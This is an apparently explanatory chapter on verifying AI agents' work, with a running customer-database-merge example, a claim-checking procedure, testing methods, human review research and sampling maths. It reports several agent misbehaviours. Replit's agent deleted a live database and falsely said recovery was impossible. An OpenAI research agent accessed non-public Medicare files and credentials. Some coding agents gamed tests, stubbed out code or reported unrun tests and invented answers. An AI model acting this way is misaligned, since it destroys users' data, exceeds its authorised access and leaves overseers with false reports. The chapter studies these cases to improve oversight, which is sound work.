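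The best evidence depends on the claim. If an agent claims to have deleted a record, the database's log is better evidence than the transcript, because a tool can return a success message without deleting anything. If the agent claims to have run tests, the transcript is often the only evidence, since tests on the agent's own machine may leave no trace anywhere else. A complete transcript can also prove that the agent never ran them.

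Some of the text in these records comes from the agent. If the agent writes "the tests passed" between two tool calls, the harness stores that sentence in the transcript, but the sentence is still only the agent's claim. The same is true of the messages an agent attaches to saved versions of a project. In the database illustration, the agent's script writes the log of duplicates, so the company should treat that log as part of the work it is checking.

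The way an agent accesses a system affects how good the records are. Zhu and Cai point out that when an agent calls a service through a defined interface, the service can identify the caller, check the request and record it. They add that a narrow coding agent with tests and a list of changed lines may be easier to verify than a stronger model that navigates an account by looking at the screen.

Most of this record-keeping has to be set up before the run. Many databases don't keep a detailed audit log unless somebody turns it on. The agent should have its own login, because if it uses an employee's, nobody can tell from the log which of them made a change. The logs should also be stored where the agent can't edit or delete them. An agent with full administrative rights could erase an audit log, and one with permission to overwrite a project's shared history could remove the versions that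 show what it changed.

### Matching claims to actions

To compare a report with the records, a person can go through it claim by claim:

1. *List the claims.* Copy out each statement of fact and split any that combine several. "Everything is merged and all tests pass" contains at least two. Leave out plans, and estimates that the agent labels as estimates.
2. *Decide what evidence each claim needs.* Work out which tool call or log entry must exist if the claim is true. Doing this before searching makes it harder to accept something that only looks related.
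3. *Find the action.* Search the transcript for the command, or the system's log for the change. A test must come after the agent's last change to whatever it tests, because an earlier pass doesn't apply to the final version.
4. *Read the output.* The test program may have skipped some tests or found none to run. A notice that a background job has finished doesn't show what the job produced.
5. *Mark the claim.* It is *supported* if the output bears out the whole claim, *contradicted* if the output or a log conflicts with it, and *unsupported* if the action is missing or its output doesn't settle the matter.

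An agent that never ran a test command has no basis for reporting that all tests passed, though the tests might pass if somebody ran them.

The fourth step is easy to skip. The agent that invented sixteen answers from its user had called the question tool each time, but the replies were empty. Someone who checked only for the calls would have marked its claims as supported.

The person can save time by asking the agent where in the transcript to find the evidence for each claim. This does no harm as long as the person reads the output there and looks for later runs of the same test, because the agent may point to a run that passed and leave out one that failed later. If the report is long, it makes sense to check the claims that affect the person's next steps first.

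### Five claims from the database job

Suppose the agent in the illustration follows the brief from the earlier section and makes these five claims at the end. The company has kept the transcript and the log from its firewall, the program that controls connections to the internet.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the company finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I processed all 40,000 records." | The script's count of the records it read | The script read 39,700 records and printed a warning about a dropped connection. | Contradicted |
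| "The new table holds 37,300 customers." | A count made after the last change to the table | The agent's last query returned 37,300, and it changed nothing afterwards. | Supported |
| "All tests pass." | A test command and its output | The agent wrote a file with twelve tests but never ran it. | Unsupported |
| "Every logged duplicate meets the matching rule." | A check of all 2,400 duplicates | The agent checked the first 100, and all of them met the rule. | Unsupported |
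| "I sent no customer data outside the company." | The firewall's log for the whole run | The only connections were to the AI model's provider, which the company had approved for this data. | Supported, apart from the approved provider |

The first claim means the company can't accept the merge, because 300 records are missing. The company's completion test would reveal the missing records too, but the transcript also shows the probable cause, which makes the repair easier.

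The company can run the missing checks for the two unsupported claims itself. The fourth claim would have been supported if the agent had limited it to the 100 duplicates it checked. Those 100 may not resemble the other 2,300, especially if the script processed one database before the other.

The company needs the firewall's log to check the last claim. Even if the transcript contains no command that sends data, a script or an installed program could have sent some without printing anything. The log also records those connections, provided all traffic from the agent's machine passes through the firewall.

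This procedure finds false statements but not omissions. To find omissions, the company has to search the records for errors, blocked requests, deletions and external messages, then check whether the agent mentioned each one. Here it would find the warning about the dropped connection, which the agent did not report.

Even if every claim is supported, the merge may be wrong, so the company still has to test the merged table.

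### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the code. It admitted this when Lemkin questioned it and, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, called the deletion "a catastrophic error in judgment". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database.

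However, the agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. Lemkin asked about rollback, a function that returns a project to an earlier state. In a post of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had told him rollback didn't support databases and that it had destroyed all earlier versions. He then found that rollback worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, so the accounts differ on how he got the data back, but they agree that he did. Masad also said that Replit had backups.

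Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its claim that a rollback wouldn't work or not known about the recovery options. To support the claim, the agent would have needed a failed rollback or instructions that ruled one out. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback that includes database changes, so reading it would at least have cast doubt on the claim. Lemkin tested the claim by trying the rollback, which settled the question.

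The false claim could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. Someone who believed it would have had no reason to attempt a rollback and might have started rebuilding the database. An agent's claim that something is impossible should therefore be checked in the same way as its claim to have finished a task.

Masad announced that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. The company was also improving its rollback system and building a "planning-only" mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. These changes limit what an agent can destroy and make recovery easier, but they don't make the agent's account of a failure more accurate.

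### The Medicare portal

In the Replit case, the user saw the damage straight away. A 2026 case was harder to discover because the agent left nothing visibly broken.

In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't intend to release. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, the agent was supposed to use published statistics but had difficulty finding them. Without OpenAI's authorisation, it gained access to non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with figures about Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's review has found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records.

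| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent accesses the non-public files. |
| 11 or 12 August | OpenAI discovers the access. |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the e-mail. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline. |
| Late September | The Australian government makes the incident public. |

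TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government released to parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI therefore took about 54 days to discover the access and another 30 to report it. It sent the report to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for a day and a half.

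OpenAI found the access in its own records of past runs. It had begun searching earlier training and evaluation runs for similar incidents after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Nobody seems to have been alerted by the portal's own logs. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

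Services Australia checked OpenAI's account for itself. Its testers confirmed that the weakness existed, and its security team went through the agency's own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI had reported. This is the same comparison as in the database job, except that the report came from the company running the agent.

One of the claims later changed. In its e-mail of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials (login details such as passwords and keys). A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September also reported no evidence of this. But OpenAI's statement of 28 September, as reproduced by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. OpenAI may have found more in the meantime or may have used the word differently. Either way, the first "no evidence" depended on how much OpenAI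 had searched by then, and a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the agent had accessed no credentials.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better. It has cut off live internet access in these research environments, where agents now see stored copies of web pages, and has expanded its monitoring. It also claims that its current monitoring would have detected the access and alerted staff, but outsiders can't easily check this. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the Australian government has since proposed a law requiring AI companies to disclose such incidents rapidly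 and allow independent evaluation of their models.

### Where records fall short

Records show what an agent did more reliably than why it did it. When Lemkin pressed Replit's agent to explain the deletion, it said, among other things, that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. The agent gave this explanation afterwards, so it isn't a record of what caused the deletion. The reasoning that some harnesses save during a run is better evidence because it dates from the time of the action, but it is still the model's own account and may be incomplete.

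Records also do not always show whether an agent was allowed to do something. OpenAI's review also found that its agents had used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics from a health agency in Victoria. OpenAI knew what they had retrieved, but whether the information should have been accessible depended on the agency's policies. In the database job, the brief and the permissions define what the agent was allowed to do, so the company should keep them with the transcript.

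Records can be far too long for a person to read. OpenAI is using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data, which would take a person 66 million years to read, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. The search costs more than $500,000 a day, and the company has notified over 100 organisations. It is still going back through the records month by month, so the number of incidents found so far is a minimum.

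Even a single run can produce a transcript hundreds of pages long. A person who starts from the claims in the agent's report can search the transcript for a few actions instead of reading all of it. Finding what the report left out takes longer, because an error message may not contain any of the words the person searches for.

Parts of a record may also be missing. Some harnesses shorten long outputs, and when an agent passes work to other agents, their actions may be in separate transcripts. These gaps matter most for claims that something didn't happen. Before concluding that the agent ran no tests, the company in the illustration should check that the transcript covers the whole run, including any scripts that could have started the tests. If there is a gap, the agent's claim that it ran tests is still unsupported, but the company can't accuse the agent of making it up.

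Finally, a full record may hold private data. When the agent in the illustration looks at customer records, the customers' names and addresses go into the transcript, as does any password that a command prints. An outside reviewer who receives the transcript also receives this data. The company can reduce the risk by having the agent print counts instead of whole records, masking names before sharing the transcript, and limiting who can open the original.

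Deleting records early also protects privacy, but it destroys evidence. OpenAI discovered the Medicare access 54 days after it happened, and a company that kept transcripts for only 30 days would already have deleted the one it needed. For the database job, the company could keep the transcript at least as long as it keeps the backups of the old databases. Then, if a customer complains about a missing record, it can find out what the agent did and restore the record.

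## Testing the result without relying on the agent

After comparing the report with the record, somebody still has to test the result. Most agents test their own work, but this seems to offer little protection. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 chains of 20 programming requests drawn from the history of real projects. An agent submitted its code for each request once it believed the code was right. A grading program in a separate environment then ran hidden tests, and the agent went on to the next request, building on its own code without learning the test results. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of an unnoticed mistake.

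On average, the agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of chains of requests. Part of this drop would occur even if the requests were independent, since twenty requests that each have a 95% chance of success all succeed only 36% of the time. Earlier mistakes also made later ones more likely. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code.

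Even a very short message from outside helped. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents only that verification had failed and let them attempt one repair, average completion rose to 59%. The agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes after this message, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. Some repairs damaged other code, and the share of chains in which a previously passing test failed rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Every test is therefore worth rerunning after a repair, including those that passed before.

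### Five methods and the faults they find

| Method | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the end state | Missing, misplaced or visibly wrong results | Faults in places where nobody looks |
| Run held-out tests | Wrong behaviour in the prepared cases, including tricks that work only on the visible tests | Requirements that nobody turned into a test |
| Compare with the old system on the same inputs | Unintended changes | Old errors that the new system repeats |
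| Rerun from a clean start | Dependence on leftover files, edits by hand or one computer's settings | A mistake that recurs on every run |
| Reconcile totals | Lost, added or double-counted records and money | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |

*Inspecting the end state* works best when the checker accesses the result the same way its users will. In the database illustration, an employee could use the shop's own customer screen to look up twenty customers they know. They would also find out if the table is correct but the shop's software can't read it, which they couldn't learn by querying the table alone.

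*Held-out tests* need cases with known answers. *Comparing two systems* is useful when nobody has worked out the right answer for every input, because the old system's output can serve as a reference. The company could produce last month's newsletter list from both the old databases and the merged one. The new list should have fewer repeated names but still include every e-mail address on the old list. Somebody has to explain each difference, since some will be improvements rather than errors.

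*A rerun from a clean start* tests whether the agent's files are enough to produce its result. Suppose the merge script fails on 40 records and the agent corrects them by hand in the new table. The script is still wrong, so the 40 errors will return when the company runs it on current data. To find them, the company can take fresh copies of the old databases, run the script on another computer and compare the output with the agent's table.

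*Reconciliation*, the method behind the first condition of the company's completion test, comes from accounting. It takes little work and covers every record, but it doesn't show whether each record is right. Some fields have stronger checks, such as programs that verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, but most jobs need a combination of these five.

### A perfect score without the requested library

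A correct test can still fail to check for what the person wanted. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table for Angular, a framework for building websites. Both agents were GitHub's Copilot, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. They had to deliver a library, which is a set of parts that other programs can reuse. A working version for another framework served as the specification, so there was little doubt about how the table should behave.

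The researchers had 222 tests of behaviour, such as whether clicking a column heading sorts the rows. These tests needed a web page to click on, so they ran on a demonstration page that was meant to use the library. In the first condition, the agents had no access to the tests. In the second, they could run them and see which failed, but the instructions described the tests as a development aid and not the goal. The third condition left out that warning and some other guidance. Each agent worked three times under each condition, for 18 runs in total.

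Ma and colleagues then read the code for four of the table's features (selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and navigating by keyboard) to check whether the demonstration page used the library for each one. The last column of the results table gives the number of features for which it didn't.

| Access to the tests | Agent | Tests passed, of 222 | Parts not using the library, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
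| None | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| With the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| With the warning | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Without the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Without the warning | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

The GPT agent that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. In the other 11 runs with access, the agents scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those runs the demonstration page did some of the library's work. In 12 cases the library contained a working part that the page didn't use, and in eight it had no working part. A developer who installed such a library would have found it incomplete or untested, despite the near-perfect score.

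To confirm this, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries and ran the tests again. In one GPT run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed with the library's resizing code switched off. In a Claude run that had also scored 222, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. Anyone can check a test this way, by deliberately breaking the part it is supposed to cover. If the test still passes, it isn't covering that part.

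One GPT agent reported that it had built the parts for sorting, selection and resizing and that 222 tests had passed. The tests had passed, but the agent had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. Comparing the report with the transcript would not have been enough to catch this.

The agents without access to the 222 tests built real but unfinished libraries. They mostly wrote tests of individual functions and didn't try the table in a browser. One considered a browser test but decided its existing tests were enough, and its table then failed 33 of the 222. Giving agents the tests greatly improved the table's behaviour, but people still need to check whatever those tests don't cover. In this case, the check could be a small program, written by somebody else, that uses only the library.

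The experiment covers one task with three runs per combination, so it can't show how common the problem is. Claude also avoided the problem in all three runs with the warning. For the runs without access, the researchers had to write the demonstration pages themselves. They estimate that this could have shifted a score by up to eight tests, which is too little to explain the gap between the conditions.

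The same problem could occur in the database job if the agent created one table for the tests and another for the shop. The company's queries should read the table that the shop will use.

### Code that passes but isn't acceptable

Whether a result that passes its tests is good enough also depends on standards that are hard to put into a test. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). PRs, or pull requests, are proposed code changes, and maintainers are the developers who decide which ones enter a software project. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes by AI agents, without knowing whether an AI or a person had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automated tests, and 265 of the changes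 had passed those tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as the best possible score, so an acceptance rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

They gave three main reasons for rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the original problem. Poor code quality, such as code that ignores the project's conventions, matters a good deal in a project that many people will maintain for years, but much less in a merge script that a company will use once. The other two problems would worry almost anyone, and people usually expect tests to catch them.

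The study probably overstates the problem for current agents in ordinary use. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had one attempt, without the chance a human developer would have to respond to comments. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. The maintainers also couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks. However, METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. In a small earlier study in 2025, METR reviewed 15 changes by an older Claude model and found none ready to merge, although four had passed the hidden tests.

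### When the test is wrong

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the same benchmark's 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the rate doesn't apply to the rest. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

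In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a program that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked things nobody had asked for. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

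Maintainers in METR's study also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid work for only one problem. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR looked at whether the tests had rejected one. The two results can both be right, because an agent's attempt at a problem with a flawed test may be wrong anyway.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* gives a reason such flaws are common. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check their own change, not every possible solution. A person who reuses a project's old tests to judge an agent can run into the same problem.

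When a held-out test fails, the person should check whether the brief contained the requirement before blaming the agent. Trying the test on known cases before the run also helps. For the database job, an employee could merge 20 records by hand and check that the company's queries pass on the result, then delete one record and check that the queries fail.

Held-out tests also have to stay secret from the people who train the models. OpenAI found that every model it examined could reproduce some of the benchmark's problems or solutions, which are public. In one case, GPT-5.2 had learned in training, from a project's release notes, about an option that the tests required but the task description didn't mention. Test cases from a company's private records are much less likely to have been in a model's training data.

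Agents increasingly include tests in the code they submit, but this is weak evidence of quality. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source projects. The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of the rise came from Codex, which entered the data in May and reached 58% in July. Devin, the only agent in the January data, stayed at roughly a third.

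Haque and colleagues didn't assess whether the tests could find faults. They also counted changes to existing tests, so an agent that altered a failing test to match its own mistake would have raised the figure. Codex's tests changed after the first submission in 4% of cases and Devin's in 59%, but the researchers couldn't tell from the data whether a person or the agent made the later changes. Projects accepted pull requests with and without tests at similar rates, except that they accepted 44% of Devin's with tests and 61% without. A reviewer should look closely at any change to an existing test, because that test may have been the only independent check on the work.

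### Moving Bun to another programming language

Some jobs begin with an unusually thorough set of tests. For example, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having Claude translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a form the computer can run, rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. The old version had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

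Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. The Linux test suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks, including some for memory leaks and heavy loads. In the first full run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. At least one test failed because of an improvement. It expected an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 nested levels, but the Rust version could read the file.

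Weaker completion tests caused problems during the work. When Sumner told Claude to make all the code compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, so the code could have compiled without working. He changed the instructions, and the problem stopped within hours.

Sumner merged the Rust version only after every test passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. He checked for himself that the tests were running, since a skipped test can't fail, and says that nobody skipped or deleted any. He also tried commands by hand and read much of the new code beside the old. Two AI reviewers examined each piece of translated code before Claude committed it. He didn't yet consider the program ready for a full release.

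By 8 July, less than two months after the merge, users and developers had found 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Sumner says the team has fixed all of them and describes four in detail.

| Fault | Cause |
|---|---|
| Live updating of web pages failed in some projects. | Rust removes certain checks from release versions, and one of these checks also did necessary work. |
| Some text with an odd number of bytes crashed the program. | The old code ignored the leftover byte, while the Rust function stopped with an error. |
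| Some large projects crashed. | Claude had left in a placeholder value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. |
| A stray letter appeared after some package names. | The new code looked for colour markers after inserting the names, not before. |

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which is hard to notice in a line-by-line comparison. The live-updating failure occurred only in release versions, so testing only the development version would have missed it. The storage limit affected only projects with a very large number of file names.

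The team also added checks after the merge. An AI security tool reviewed the code eleven times. The team used fuzzing, which is automated testing with unusual inputs, to run Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files) 100 billion times. This led to about 15 proposed fixes. The Rust version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so this isn't an independent account, but outsiders can check parts of it. Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program on his own computer and found the new Bun version number and a list of 563 Rust file names, which supports the claim that Anthropic already uses the Rust version in its product. The count of 19 faults includes only those people had noticed by July. Claude could also see the tests while it worked, so they weren't held out. The case gives good reason to trust agents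 with a large translation when the old system has tests this thorough, but few projects do.

### The missing 150 customers

In a new variant of the database illustration, with its own numbers, the agent reports that the merge is complete and all tests pass. The company applies the first condition of its completion test to the actual tables:

40,000 records in − 38,650 records out − 1,200 logged duplicates = 150 unaccounted for

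This is enough for the company to reject the claim of completion, but it doesn't yet know what happened to the 150 records. The script may have lost them, or merged them correctly and failed to log them. Lost and double-counted records may also have partly cancelled out.

The company therefore runs its query for individual record numbers. It finds no record twice and lists exactly 150 that appear in neither the new table nor the log. It also counts the two old databases separately:

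| | Database A | Database B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in | 25,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 |
| In the new table | 24,300 | 14,350 | 38,650 |
| Logged as duplicates | 700 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Missing | 0 | 150 | 150 |

All the missing records come from database B, and none has a date of birth. The matching rule in the brief compares dates of birth, and the agent's script discarded every record without one before matching. The agent's own tests then compared the new table with the records that remained, so they passed. An employee who looked up twenty customers would probably not have noticed the problem, because fewer than one record in 250 is missing.

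The company sends the agent the list and the reason, and the agent corrects the script. The company then takes fresh copies of the old databases and runs the corrected script on them itself. Under the matching rule, a record without a date of birth can't count as a duplicate, so all 150 should appear in the new table. The new count is 38,800 records and 1,200 logged duplicates, which add up to 40,000. The query for individual record numbers finds none missing or repeated.

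The totals can't reveal wrongly merged customers, so the company next runs the script on its 100 held-out pairs. The script keeps the couples and the father and son apart, but it fails to merge three pairs of records belonging to customers who changed both their surname and their e-mail address. The agent followed the brief, but the company's own rule was too strict. The company keeps the rule because leaving one customer with two records causes less trouble than merging two customers into one record. It asks its staff to merge duplicate records when a customer points them out.

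## Human review when there is more work than people can read

Tests settle many questions about an agent's work, but some need a person's judgement, such as whether two similar records belong to the same customer. Agents can produce work of this kind faster than people can judge it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents generate, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions.

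### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target for each developer to use AI to double their merged pull requests per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

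| Share of pull requests | Before | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew much faster than their percentage of the total, because the total volume tripled. If the first row and the volume figures cover roughly the same months, that number rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Reviewers may have read some of these carefully.

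Reviews with comments didn't get faster either. The slowest tenth of pull requests with such a review took at least 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026, up from about 63 hours before volume rose. The company kept up by letting more work bypass human review.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. Developers did not fix bugs soon after merging AI-written code any more often than expected given how busy they were. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and the researchers had no data on outages or undiscovered faults.

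The study measures AI's effect on output more reliably than its effect on review. To estimate the effect on output, the researchers compared each developer before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level at April 2026 usage. This is lower than 2.09 because it removes company-wide trends. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The review figures have no comparison group. They show what happened at one company with unlimited AI budgets, but not how much of the change AI caused or whether the lost reviews would have found anything.

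### What review costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide for managers, estimates that human oversight often makes up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running an agent on a banking customer-service task. Tokens, the units of text AI providers charge for, make up 20 to 25%. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an employee of the database company MongoDB, repeats the figures and warns that requiring human approval too broadly can cancel the savings from automation.

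These shares are a consultancy's estimate for one kind of task, and McKinsey doesn't say how it calculated them or how many agents or banks it studied. An agent can still be a good investment when the share for oversight is large. In McKinsey's example of opening a bank account, several teams oversee the agents, but the total cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. One possible reason is that some systems are better at indicating which of their results are doubtful.

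A calculation can show whether checking everything saves time. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every line of a financial brief takes 27 minutes, and an error that gets through wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every line therefore saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. This assumes that the check always finds the error. If it finds only 60% of errors, the threshold rises to 7.5%.

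### Why reviewers miss faults

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. People corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable view of AI.

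In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people checking a coding agent. They gave 36 participants, all with at least basic programming skills, six small tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite a fault in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

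Participants found and fixed the silent faults in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a weak safeguard. Time spent was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair. Skill also seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

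A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and overall participants caught silent faults about equally often before and after seeing a visible failure. They did better in the second half of the session (51%, compared with 28% in the first), after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. Either the feedback or practice could explain the improvement.

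*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled research on oversight uses artificial tasks. At work, people may take more care with code they will have to maintain, but they may also be more tired and rushed.

Better displays don't necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. The last study tested a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than with the old display. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

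### How oversight can weaken the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents gradually erodes the skills it requires. People who oversee agents develop approval fatigue. They also do less of the underlying work themselves and lose practice at it, which leaves them badly prepared to notice a rare, serious error. If developers treat approval as a sign of success in training, models may also learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve.

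This position paper relies on other people's research, some of it on older kinds of automation and some on people's own impressions of losing skills. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result takes much less effort than keeping track of a plan while an agent carries it out. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because frequent users of agents were neither better nor worse at finding faults, and a single session can't reveal a slow loss of skill.

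The table applies five of the paper's many proposed remedies to the database example and adds the main drawback of each.

| Remedy | In the database job | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record one's own view first | The reviewer decides whether two records match before seeing the agent's answer. | The reviewer repeats part of the work. |
| Ask for reasons | Before approving the merge, the reviewer writes down what evidence would change their mind. | It takes time, and the answers may become routine. |
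| Plant known errors | A colleague adds wrong merges to the review copy. | Somebody has to prepare, track and remove them. |
| Breaks and rotation | Reviewers stop or change tasks after a fixed period. | The company needs more trained people. |
| Practice without AI | Staff regularly match some records by hand. | The company gives up some of the time it hoped to save. |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers given a target for catching planted errors may learn to look for those and neglect other faults. The researchers haven't tested the remedies together, so it makes sense to start by using them on decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

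### Checking a random sample

If people can't read everything, they can read a random sample and use it to estimate how common faults are in the whole batch. If a share p of the records is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen records include no faulty one is about (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 records, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So if reviewers find no faults in 300 records, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is at most about 1%, which could still mean 400 faulty records in a batch of 40,000. For any sample without faults, dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this upper limit.

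A sample can easily miss a rarer fault. In the illustration, the agent's script lost 150 of the 40,000 records. The chance that a random sample of 300 includes none of them is (1 − 150/40,000)³⁰⁰, or about 32%. The company would need a sample of about 800 to reduce this chance to 5%. At one minute per record, checking them would take more than 13 hours, compared with five hours for 300. The sample also has to come from the old databases, because the lost records aren't in the new table.

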